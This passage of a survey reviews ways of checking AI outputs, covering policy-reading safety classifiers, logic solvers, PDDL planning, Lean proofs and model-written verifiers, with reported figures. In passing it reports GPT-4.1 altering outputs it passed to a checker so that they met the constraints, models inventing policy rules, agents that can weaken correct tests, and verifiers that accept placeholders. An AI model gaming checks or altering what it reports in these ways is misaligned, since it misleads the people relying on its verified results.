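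OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) presented two open models that take a written policy and a message as input and reason about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy for finding posts about cheating, and a review site could write one for finding fake reviews. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts these models with "prebaked" ones such as LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, which have a fixed definition of unsafe content.

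The method grew out of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained the tool on example policies and messages, rewarding it when its verdict matched a human expert's. People still supply labels to teach the general skill of applying a policy, but they do not need to label new examples for each policy.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gave the models several policies at once and counted a message as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy.

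| Model | Messages classified correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% |

These percentages are low partly because the measure is strict. With five policies and independent errors, a model that is right 86% of the time under each policy would get all five right for only 47% of messages. The difference between the two 120b models suggests that training can improve how well a model applies written policies.

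OpenAI found that classifiers trained for one purpose on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the new models, which work from a written policy, but it gives no figures. It recommends considering such a classifier for complex risks. Reading a policy is also slow, and in some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power. To reduce this computation, the company uses small conventional classifiers to pick out the messages that need a closer look.

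The model's written reasoning can help a user find unclear passages in a policy. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy.

### General skills for monitoring one's own thinking

The most ambitious proposals aim to teach a model when and how to check itself on any task. Psychologists call this metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, argues that current models are weak at it. For example, models often invent an answer when they should admit they don't know.

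Johnson and colleagues distinguish strategies for solving a problem from metacognitive strategies for managing those strategies. Metacognitive strategies include looking for missing information, choosing between strategies that give conflicting advice, and checking whether a result is plausible. For example, a heart specialist can recognize, without learning a new medical fact, that some information is missing and consult a junior colleague who knows the patient better.

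They doubt that ordinary training will produce such skills, because it rewards a model's output and not the reasoning behind it. A model can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest several remedies:

- Developers could first train a model to recognize which strategy a situation calls for, and then train it to carry the strategy out.
- They could reward a model only if both its strategy and its answer are right.
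- They could build in checkpoints at which the model stops if its confidence is too low, and then tries again or asks for outside verification.
- They could add a separate "auditor" trained to find contradictions and gaps in the model's reasoning.

Johnson and colleagues tested none of these designs. The first two also require someone to decide which strategy was right in each case. The article suggests comparing the model with a wise human, which would again make people the source of the standard.

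Oh (2025), in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, tested a much simpler system based on a psychological theory of metacognition from 1979. It gives a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the following routine:

1. Rate the problem's difficulty d from 0 to 1 without solving it.
2. Choose one of 20 problem-solving strategies and write a solution. The limit on its length is 400 + 400·d tokens, so harder problems get more room.
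3. Score the solution from 0 to 1 on whether its steps connect, whether the approach is reasonable, whether the calculations are right, and whether it answers the question.
4. Stop if the average score is at least 0.85. Otherwise, try again, up to three times in all, and submit the solution with the highest score.

The system solved 75.4% of 659 GSM8K problems. Self-Refine, in which the model repeatedly criticizes and revises its answer, solved 68.4%. Self-Verification, which checks candidates by working backward from their answers, solved 67.1%. The system took about 38% longer per problem than Self-Refine but needed an average of 1.3 attempts instead of 2.0.

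Oh attributes the improvement to better first attempts, which would mean that planning helped more than checking. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test a version without the planning or one without the scoring. Oh also considers a model's verification of its own work unreliable and suggests using a larger model or an external checker instead.

The study covers only one model and one kind of problem, and Oh ran each method only once. Its list of strategies was not general, because it came from earlier work in which GPT-4 labeled the skills needed for GSM8K problems. The small model therefore used a stronger model's analysis of the same kind of task.

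## Logic solvers and proof checkers as general verifiers

When the steps of an argument are formulas, a program can check them without a language model's judgment. From "if A, then B" and "A", it can conclude B, whether A concerns a tax law, a robot arm or a prime number. The program and its rules of inference stay the same across tasks while the formulas change, so formal logic comes closest to a single verifier for many tasks. For the planning critics, by contrast, people had to write new programs for each kind of plan.

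When a task is stated in ordinary language, a language model usually translates it into formulas, and the verdict depends on the accuracy of that translation.

### A scheduling request in formulas

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a one-hour meeting on Tuesday, with three constraints:

- The meeting must take place between 9:00 and 17:00.
- It must not overlap with Ana's appointment from 10:00 to 12:00.
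- It can start at noon or later only if it is online.

Let s be the starting hour and let o mean that the meeting is online. The constraints become:

1. s ≥ 9 and s + 1 ≤ 17
2. s + 1 ≤ 10 or s ≥ 12
3. if s ≥ 12, then o

A solver such as Z3 searches for values that make a whole set of formulas true. The verifier tests an answer by adding it to the set. If the assistant books an in-person meeting at 14:00, then s is 14 and o is false. The first two formulas hold but the third does not, so the solver reports that the set has no solution and the verifier rejects the booking. An online meeting at 14:00 would pass, and so would an in-person meeting at 9:00.

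The solver can also test a conclusion, such as "an in-person meeting has to start at 9:00". It adds the conclusion's negation (the meeting is in person and s is not 9) and searches for a solution. For an in-person meeting, formula 3 rules out noon or later, formula 2 then requires s ≤ 9, and formula 1 requires s ≥ 9. That leaves only s = 9, which the negation excludes, so no solution exists and the conclusion follows.

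Now suppose the model misreads "only if" and writes formula 3 as "if o, then s ≥ 12". The in-person meeting at 14:00 passes, because the new formula restricts only online meetings. The solver also rejects an online meeting at 9:00, which the user would have allowed. The solver is still sound and complete for the formulas, but they no longer express the request.

Some mistranslations are easier to notice. If the model writes "and" instead of "or" in formula 2, no starting time satisfies the formulas. A solver proves a claim by adding its opposite and finding no solution, so it would declare any claim proved from contradictory formulas. *VERUS-LM* (2025), a system that translates problem descriptions into logic, treats such a contradiction as a sign of mistranslation and asks the model to repair the formulas. This test would miss the reversed "only if" because it doesn't create a contradiction.

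### Instructions as constraints

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, apply this approach to instructions of any kind. Their verifier, NSVIF, receives an instruction and a model's output and works as follows:

1. A model lists the constraints in the instruction and writes a Z3 program that combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "if".
2. It sorts them into logic constraints, such as a word count, and semantic constraints, such as a positive tone.
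3. It writes a short Python program to check each logic constraint and a short prompt for a judge to check each semantic one. If a program still fails after repeated repairs, a judge takes over that constraint too.
4. Z3 combines the results into a verdict, and NSVIF reports which constraints the output violated.

Z3's part is small, since it only combines results that code or a judge has already produced.

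To test NSVIF, Su and colleagues built VIFBench, which has 820 instruction-output pairs, including 391 in which the output follows the instruction. All the instructions are for English writing tasks with two to ten constraints. The logic constraints include word counts and required keywords, and the semantic ones cover only topic and tone. The following rates are calculated from the error counts, with GPT-4.1 as the model throughout.

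| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 99.5% | 19.1% | 0.19 |
| Judge with an optimized prompt | 55.8% | 90.4% | 0.46 |
| Judge prompted to debate in three roles | 84.7% | 72.7% | 0.57 |
| NSVIF without Python checks | 87.5% | 81.1% | 0.69 |
| NSVIF | 95.4% | 94.6% | 0.90 |

Su and colleagues mainly report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of accepted outputs that are correct. NSVIF scored 94.8% and the plain judge scored 69.1%. Accepting every output would have scored 64.6%, so the plain judge was barely better than no verifier. The plain judge tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words, which explains why the Python checks helped so much.

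NSVIF needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 score fell to 37.3%, against 66.6% for a plain judge. The small model found all the constraints in 734 of the instructions but put at least one in the wrong category in 508. For example, it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". The F1 scores exaggerate the judge's advantage because the judge accepted nearly everything. NSVIF had higher accuracy, at 60.4% to 54.1%.

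NSVIF made 41 mistakes with GPT-4.1, none of them caused by faulty inference in Z3. In all 23 wrong acceptances, GPT-4.1 altered the output while passing it to the checker, and the altered text met the constraints. Copying the text with ordinary code would presumably prevent this. Of the 18 wrong rejections, 12 came from a judge's verdict on a semantic constraint, four from a judge that had replaced a failed program, one from a constraint that GPT-4.1 had invented, and one from GPT-4.1 altering the text.

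NSVIF's explanations also helped GPT-4.1 correct its output. In a small test of nine instructions, GPT-4.1 produced an acceptable text for all nine within five rounds when told which constraint it had violated. When told only that its text had failed, it did not succeed on three of them in 15 rounds.

VIFBench suits NSVIF well, because each instruction states all its requirements and code can check most of them. The refund task would be harder. The task's text does not mention the confirmation rule, and NSVIF looks only at the output, so it might accept a message claiming a refund that never happened. Su and colleagues plan to add tools that read the state of other systems. With the full policy and a record of events, a solver could check that a confirmation came before the refund, but a model would still have to decide whether "fine, whatever" was a confirmation.

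### Chains of reasoning

Checking a chain of reasoning is harder than checking an instruction, because people and models leave many premises unstated. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, have a model supply them. Their system handles each step as follows:

1. The model translates the step into a formula, adding new terms to its vocabulary if necessary. If several attempts fail, the step counts as untranslatable.
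2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts what is already established or follows from it.
3. If it does neither, the model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense. Z3 discards premises that contradict earlier formulas and tests whether the step now follows. If not, the step counts as ungrounded.

A judge can also review the premises. The chain passes if every step follows.

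In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the step to check is that he is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing established so far concerns his age, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step then follows. Z3 would find a claim of "at most 15" ungrounded. Feng and colleagues write that this claim would contradict the premise, but the premise sets only an upper limit, and a 14-year-old satisfies both.

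Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter's puzzles with artificial rules, biomedical questions, and questions about US tax law. In the last column, a chain counts as correct if its final answer was right.

| Problems | Chains that passed | Right answers among these | Right answers overall | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 0.45 |
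| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.05 |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 0.07 |

Feng and colleagues say that passing VeriCoT's check strongly predicts a correct answer. This holds for ProofWriter, but on biomedical questions the answers that passed were right only slightly more often than the rest. VeriCoT also rejected more than four fifths of the reasoning chains that reached right answers on tax questions, though some of these may have deserved rejection because their reasoning was faulty.

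The results also depend heavily on the premises the model supplies. Without them, at most 3.3% of chains passed in any of the three fields. A judge found most of these premises acceptable, but the judge was also a language model.

Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. Other steps could not be expressed in VeriCoT's logic. In one tax case, the model wrote that "there might be jurisdictional implications", but VeriCoT's formulas cannot express possibility. The step was unnecessary, and the chain passed once the model removed it.

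*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of individual steps that were verified. A step counts as unverified if its translation fails or if it does not follow, so the share of steps that could be translated is at least as high as the share verified. An average of 63% of GPT-4o-mini's steps passed across eight sets of problems, while the share for Gemini 2.5 ranged from 24% to 47%. On ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, Gemini answered 99% of the problems correctly, but only 36% of its steps passed. The check probably rejected many sound steps, perhaps because Gemini left out premises that the solver needed.

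LogicTrack checks each step as the model writes it, so that a mistake can't spread to later steps. The model states the context, any background assumptions and the conclusion separately. The step's score is

λ·F + (1 − λ)·V,

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. F is 1 if the assumptions come from the problem or are acceptable common sense and do not contradict one another, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the assumptions contradict it or the translation fails, and a value in between if the solver can't decide. When the score is too low, the model receives a report of the problem and writes the step again.

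With these retries, the average share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that passed rose from 63% to 81%, and its overall accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. But its accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from exams, fell from 62% to 55%, and the share of Gemini's steps that passed fell on tax law.

The solver also accounts for only part of the improvement in answers. On tax law, checking the assumptions alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.7 points, while the full score raised it by 12.9. For a small Llama model, checking the assumptions alone gave a slightly larger gain than the full score. The solver had a much larger effect on the share of steps that passed.

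Models can learn to use solvers better. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write programs for Z3, read its responses and repair their formulas. Across 37 benchmarks, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.6% to 97.0%. They caution that a program can run successfully in the solver without expressing the original problem, and assess program quality separately.

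### Planning problems

In the LLM-Modulo experiments on classical puzzles, the critic used a formal model that people had already written. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the formal model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One PDDL file states what each action requires and changes, and another lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal.

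PDDLCoder starts from an ordinary description that names the actions but does not give their preconditions or effects. In the Ring and Peg problems, for example, a robot arm moves colored rings between pegs. The model has to work out for itself that the arm cannot take a ring from underneath another. It proceeds as an agent with several tools:

1. It writes both files, and a parser reports any syntax errors.
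2. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, searches for a plan. If it finds none, it returns details such as whether the goal can be reached.
3. A second model compares the plan with the original description, without seeing the PDDL, and points out violations.
4. The agent revises the files and decides which tool to use next, for up to 50 rounds.

Another model then converts the plan into the format of a test environment, which is never shown to PDDLCoder. Laule and colleagues count a plan as applicable if every action can be carried out in order and the goal holds at the end. They ran each method once on each of 106 problems from four domains, always using DeepSeek v4 Flash as the model. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

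| Method | Elevator (20) | Hanoi (20) | Ring and Peg (30) | Satellite (36) | Total (106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 18 | 15 | 28 | 34 | 95 (89.6%) |
| NL2Plan, writes PDDL | 14 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL, writes PDDL | 15 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 37 (34.9%) |
| Direct planning, step by step | 18 | 12 | 29 | 20 | 79 (74.5%) |
| Direct planning with self-review | 16 | 8 | 25 | 25 | 74 (69.8%) |

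Adapted versions of the two earlier methods that write PDDL both did worse than asking the model for a plan directly. PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems than the best direct method, 14 of them in Satellite. It solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31b, 11 with a Qwen model and none with Llama 4 Scout, which rarely wrote valid PDDL.

An applicable plan can still be much longer than necessary, because Fast Downward was set to return the first plan it found. The test also does not establish that the PDDL describes the domain correctly, since a file with a missing precondition can produce a good plan for one problem and an impossible plan for the next. Laule and colleagues do not claim that the generated PDDL is equivalent to the original. Finally, the test does not check preferences that the stated goal omits, such as which passenger an elevator should serve first.

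With DeepSeek, PDDLCoder produced 104 plans. All were valid under the PDDL the model had written, but nine failed in the test environment. With Gemma, 31 of 96 plans failed. Most of these failures come from mistranslations like the reversed "only if", though a few may come from the final conversion, which preserved 98.1% of correct plans in a separate test. On a new task, a user would have no test environment and could not tell the faulty plans from the good ones.

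The second model catches many such errors. Without it, the number of failed plans rose from nine to 28, and the number of solved Ring and Peg problems fell from 28 to 12. A planning program guarantees that each plan obeys the PDDL, but PDDLCoder still relies on a model's judgment to catch errors in its translation.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean works with much richer statements than Z3 usually handles, but it does not have to find a proof. A person or model supplies one, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that it proves exactly the stated theorem using only definitions, accepted axioms and fixed rules. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa et al., 2026) explains that a reader who trusts the kernel and the axioms doesn't need to trust the proof's author.

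A proof file can contain shortcuts, so a careful check excludes them. The commands "sorry" and "admit" leave a proof unfinished, "native_decide" relies on code outside the kernel, and a new axiom can assume the result being proved.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved how many operations the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, requires in a standard theoretical model (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). The usual algorithm takes on the order of N·log N operations for N samples. In the model, each operation, or gate, forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. The transform needs at least a constant times N·√(log N) gates, and for any ε > 0, a constant times N·(log N)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough.

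OpenAI published a Lean proof of both bounds. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt it on a personal computer, which took about four hours. According to Maier, the rebuild contained no unfinished proofs and used only Lean's three standard axioms. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the expected statement to 1/3, the check correctly rejected the mismatch. The rebuild used Lean's standard kernel, so it would not have revealed a bug in that kernel.

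The kernel needed no new rules for Fourier transforms. By contrast, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate Python program for each of 4,707 false conjectures. An expert reviewed 177 of the programs' verdicts and agreed with 97.7% of them.

Because the kernel checks the argument, people mainly have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Maier found the Fourier statement short and readable. It defines a gate, the Fourier transform, and a transform's gate count, which is the smallest number of gates that computes it exactly. A mistake in these definitions could make the theorem worthless. For example, if one gate could add up any number of values, each output would need only one gate, so N gates would be enough for any transform with N outputs. Lean would then accept an easy proof of the upper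 bound. A reader could find this mistake in the definition of a gate without following the proof.

The proof also has limited practical value because the statement counts gates but not the time spent moving data, which dominates the running time of real programs. Maier estimates that even a perfect implementation would save at most a factor of four or five for a million samples, ignoring constant factors. OpenAI's paper also includes a related result on multiplying polynomials, but the Lean proof does not, so the kernel has not checked that result.

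Formal proofs used to be rare because writing them was extremely tedious, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). AI has changed this. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof. Checking a result now depends much less on reading the whole argument and more on comparing the formal statement with the paper's claim.

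That comparison can reveal gaps. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) examined another OpenAI proof, on how many operations matrix multiplication takes. The auditors rebuilt the proof and checked it with two separately written kernels. Part of the work gives a lower bound on the size of certain networks that test whether the items in a list are all different. The Lean statement covered these networks but not general Boolean circuits, the more familiar model, so the auditors wrote another Lean proof connecting the two. They also proved that circuits of moderate size can do the task, so the bound does not hold merely because no circuit can.

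The same kernel can check claims about planning programs. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write programs that solve every problem in a domain, along with proofs that they do. Lean accepted the proofs for 12 of 13 domains. People supplied the constraints that define a valid problem, and each proof covers only problems that meet them.

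Pereira and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol, but to write functions that help a planner find the shortest plan. Each function estimates how many actions remain, and the planner is guaranteed to find the shortest plan only if the estimate is never too high. Lean accepted proofs of this property for all 13 domains tested. The model chose its own assumptions about the problems, for example that no block has two others directly on top of it, so it could have made the proof easier by assuming too much. A separate program therefore checks that the assumptions hold for every training problem, and the planner does not use the function on any new problem that violates them. These checks exposed an error in a published set of training problems, where one tile was marked as clear although a robot was standing on it.

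## Models that write a checker for the task at hand

In PDDLCoder, a model writes a formal description that an existing planning program then works on. A model can also write the whole checker, usually in Python. Such a checker can test things that are awkward to express in logic, such as the contents of a database or the behavior of another program. It still needs a standard of correctness, and the methods differ most in where that standard comes from.

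### Tests and goal tests

In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had one model write both programs and the tests for them. For each problem in HumanEval, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes 100 programs from the problem description.
2. It receives the description again, with an instruction to check the function's correctness, and writes up to 500 tests. Each test is an input with its expected output.
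3. Every program runs on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
4. A group's score is the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. The system submits any program from the highest-scoring group.

Suppose the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, and a third program passes four tests. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, so the pair scores 6 and the third program scores 4. CodeT therefore submits one of the pair, although the third program passes more tests. This makes sense if wrong programs usually fail in different ways, because agreement is then a sign of correctness.

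With the strongest model tested, CodeT raised success on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping programs by their outputs, without using the expected answers in the tests, gave only 55.1%. On the much harder CodeContests problems, success rose from 0.7% to 2.1%.

Agreement is misleading when the model misreads a problem in the same way several times. One problem asked for a list to be sorted in an order that depends on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs summed all the values instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138). Three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored 474 (3 × 158). On 53 of 164 problems, a weaker model had written a correct program but CodeT ranked a wrong group first. Chen and colleagues attribute about four fifths of these failures to the model misunderstanding the problem description.

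Researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) compares it with newer ways of choosing programs, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard bad tests. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the model writes tests before the program and may revise either when a test fails, so it can repair a wrong test but can also weaken a correct one.

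Tests written for one programming problem don't work for the next, but a single program can work for every instance of a puzzle with fixed rules. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had a model write two functions for a whole class of problems. A successor function lists the states that one move can reach, and a goal test checks whether a state is a solution. An ordinary search program then uses both.

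In the Game of 24, for example, a state can be the list of numbers still available. A move replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient, and the goal test accepts a state if 24 is the only number left. If the test only checked whether the list contained 24, the search would return a wrong answer whenever 24 appeared while other numbers remained.

Katz and colleagues solved every instance of four search problems with a few calls to the model. Methods that consulted a model throughout the search needed hundreds of thousands of calls and solved fewer. IBM notes in its description of the project that the search is sound and complete only if both functions are correct. A person had to give feedback on the code until they were. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2024) replaced that person with unit tests and also solved every problem. Some of the tests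 were specific to the domain, so they presumably contained some of the knowledge the person had supplied.

In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) let models write functions that guide the search for harder planning problems. They wrote the goal tests by hand because they considered models "not sufficiently reliable" for that job.

### Learning checks from labeled outputs

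*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) takes a task description and a set of outputs already labeled right or wrong, then searches for a few Python functions that together reproduce the labels. The experiments used between 60 and 300 labeled outputs per benchmark, far fewer than a trained verifier usually needs.

For the first draft, a model reads the description and some labeled examples and writes up to three sets of checks. Each check returns true or false, and each set includes a rule for combining the results, usually that every check must pass. Each check also lists the fields it needs, such as the final answer or the equations in a solution, and another model call fills these in from the task and the output. The instructions forbid network access and copying labels into the code.

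The sets become nodes in a graph, with an arrow from each set to the revised versions that come from it. One step of the search goes as follows:

1. The system selects the set with the highest score, by the formula below.
2. A model acting as critic reads the code, its error rates, ten wrong outputs that it accepted and ten correct outputs that it rejected (or fewer if there are not that many). It describes the loopholes, the checks that are too strict and the information that is missing.
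3. The model, now acting as modifier, uses this criticism and the same examples to write up to three revised sets. It can add, remove or change checks, or change the rule that combines them.
4. The system runs the new sets on all the labeled outputs and adds them to the graph.

The score of a set n is

F1(n) + α·√(log(1 + T) / (1 + t(n))) − β·|V(n)| + γ·f(n).

F1(n) measures how well the set predicts the labels. The next term favors sets that the search has rarely revised, where T is the number of selections so far and t(n) is the number of times the search selected this set. The score falls as |V(n)|, the number of checks in the set, grows. The last term, f(n), is 1 if the set's TPR and TNR are both above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It keeps the search away from sets that accept or reject nearly everything.

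Suppose α is 0.5, β and γ are 0.1, and the search has made seven selections. A set of three checks with an F1 of 0.70, selected three times, scores about 0.86 if it meets the condition for f. A similar set with an F1 of 0.60, selected only once, scores about 0.91. The search would therefore revise the set with the lower F1, which may have more room to improve. After 20 steps, the system returns the set with the best F1 and uses size only to break ties.

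Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested the method on mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench), chains of function calls for travel services (ComplexFuncBench) and following instructions (IFBench). GPT-4.1 produced the outputs, each benchmark's own evaluator labeled them, and five other models each wrote a set of checks. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the first draft and the final set of checks.

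| Model writing the checks | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 28.5 → 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.6 → 73.8 | 43.7 → 56.8 | 27.7 → 62.4 | 25.7 → 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 → 62.5 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 29.4 → 81.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 38.8 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 49.9 | 47.9 → 84.9 | 41.1 → 51.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8 → 73.1 | 37.8 → 37.8 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 39.5 → 59.1 |

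These figures appear to average two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct outputs and one for recognizing wrong ones. A verifier that rejects everything would score exactly 38.8 on AIME and 27.7 on ComplexFuncBench. Five of the ten first-draft verifiers on those benchmarks got these scores, so they were probably useless. Even strong models wrote poor checks until they saw which outputs their checks had misjudged.

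The final scores are probably too favorable. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe no separate test set, so the scores come from the same outputs that guided the search. They also ran the search with up to 27 combinations of α, β and γ and reported the best result.

The best set of rules the system learned for ComplexFuncBench requires a successful call to the taxi search function if a request mentions a taxi. The final message must not contain phrases such as "unable to find", and it must not come straight after a failed call. These rules separate good outputs from bad ones in this data, but they would reject an honest report that a hotel had no rooms.

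Some of the checks also depend heavily on the model that fills in their fields. The best set of checks for AIME compares the final answer with a field called "reference_answer". The prompt for filling in the fields contains no answer key, so the model apparently has to solve the problem itself, and the Python code would then only compare two models' answers.

To test whether the checks apply to another model's outputs, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answer the same questions. They ran the first draft and final version of each set of checks, unchanged, on its answers. The final version did better in 16 of 20 cases. On ComplexFuncBench, the set written by Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 23.7 to 74.3, but GPT-5.4's stayed at 49.7 and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 49.7 to 46.1. Claude Haiku 4.5's sets showed no gain on ComplexFuncBench or LiveCodeBench.

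A verifier that rejects everything would score 49.7 on ComplexFuncBench if only three of Gemini's 240 outputs were correct. GPT-5.4's checks may therefore have rejected every output, but with so few correct outputs, the test is a poor measure of how often the checks would reject correct work. The experiment also reused the questions from the search, so it provides no evidence of performance on new questions.

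Finally, GPT-4.1 received the best checks as tools, with an instruction to run at least one of them on a draft before answering. Its accuracy rose on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.0% | 42.9% |
| ComplexFuncBench | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| IFBench | 34.7% | 51.7% |

The gain on IFBench is 51 of 300 tasks. Its instructions set limits on things like word counts, which code can test precisely and a model can easily correct. The gains on AIME and ComplexFuncBench are four tasks each. The experiment did not test GPT-4.1 reviewing its draft without tools, so some of the improvement may come from the extra review.

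To use this method, the refund shop would have to label a set of its agent's runs. The search could discover the confirmation rule if some runs had failed for lack of a confirmation and were labeled as failures. If the labels came from a checker that reads only the database, the learned checks would tend to miss the same failures.

### Writing a checker before anyone attempts the task

Zhang and colleagues built Veritas as a harness, the software that manages a model's prompts, tools and working loop. A coding agent inside the harness receives the task and the environment in its initial state, including any files and data. The agent must write a verifier without seeing a reference solution, official tests or any attempt at the task.

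After the agent writes the verifier, a short automatic check runs it. If the verifier crashes or accepts a candidate known to be wrong, such as the untouched initial state, the agent gets one chance to replace it. The competing harnesses in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also have this step. Veritas adds an evidence header, a library of domain rules and a set of authoring principles.

The evidence header lists the evidence available to the verifier. For a customer service task, this is the conversation and the database before and after it. Every check must use something on this list, and the agent must leave a requirement unchecked if none of the evidence can show whether it was met. The header also gives the database precedence over the messages, so a refund verifier would use the conversation only for the customer's consent and the agent's report.

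The header does not include the shop's consent requirement, so the agent has to get it from the task or the library. The library has 19,603 entries: 10,007 for finance, 8,821 for law, 698 for banking and 77 for airlines. The agent searches it as a set of files, chooses the rules that fit the task and cites each one in the code. It would turn a rule such as "obtain confirmation before issuing a refund" into a check that the customer agreed before the payment. But the library has no section for shops, so the agent might not find a suitable rule.

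The nine authoring principles replace the tests a programmer would normally run, since there are no candidates to test the verifier on. They are the same for every task. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the refund.

| Principle | In a refund verifier |
|---|---|
| Infer the expected outcome from the task, without a reference answer | Work out from the request which order needs a refund |
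| Judge observable results, and leave the method open | Accept a run whether it looks up the order before or after the greeting |
| Reject candidates that do nothing, do the task wrongly or only claim success | Reject "I have refunded you" if the database is unchanged |
| Accept correct candidates that differ in form | Accept a report of the refund in any wording |
| Never write a verifier that always gives the same verdict, or hide a failed check | Make sure that a missing refund leads to rejection |
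| Do not use the network, official tests or remembered answers | Do not copy a known solution to a similar task |
| Tolerate missing data and always deliver a verifier | Do not crash if a message has no text |
| Use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong | Count "go ahead" as consent, as well as "yes" |
| Check that the finished file loads and has the required function | Confirm that the verifier can run |

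The principle about weak comparisons and the final check on the file came from 32 rounds of trial changes to Veritas. Zhang and colleagues kept only four changes, these two and two others that affected benchmarks outside the main comparison.

The verifiers for customer service can use only Python's standard library, so they cannot call a model to interpret a message. They can recognize consent only by checking for certain words, the name of a tool or the order of events. "Go ahead" is easy to add to a list of acceptable phrases, but no list will cover every way a customer might agree.

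### What the additions change in practice

The library helped in the airline task, where Anthropic's Claude Code had wrongly guessed a baggage allowance of zero. With the library, it found a rule from another task that gives silver members two free bags each in ordinary economy. From that rule it guessed that basic economy probably allows one fewer, so its new checker accepted the correct booking.

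An agent can sometimes construct a test whose answer it knows. One scientific task asks for a program that locates damage on a metal plate from the signals between sensors. The plain version of OpenCode, another coding agent, wrote a verifier that only required a location somewhere on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returns the center. Veritas, which is OpenCode with the three additions, simulated damage at three known points, so it didn't need the location of any real damage. Its verifier required an answer within 3 cm of each point, and the placeholder failed because it was off by 5.7 cm.

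Another task is to predict which positions in a protein sequence carry an unnamed feature. Qwen Code and Gemini CLI, coding agents that two model vendors supply for their own models, guessed the answer and wrote verifiers that rejected the correct one. With the same models, Veritas produced a verifier that checked the format and required every predicted position to hold a cysteine, the amino acid found at every such position in the examples. This verifier accepted the correct answer. It would also accept most wrong selections of cysteines, but this weakness did not affect the score because the wrong candidates in the experiment had missing or damaged answer files.

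### Agreement with official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each generated verifier agreed with the benchmark's official one, using Cohen's κ. This statistic subtracts the agreement that would be expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = p_V·p_L + (1 − p_V)(1 − p_L).

Here p_o is the share of candidates on which the two verifiers agree, p_V is the share the generated verifier accepts, and p_L is the share the official one accepts. κ is 1 when the two verifiers always agree and 0 when a verifier gives every candidate the same verdict.

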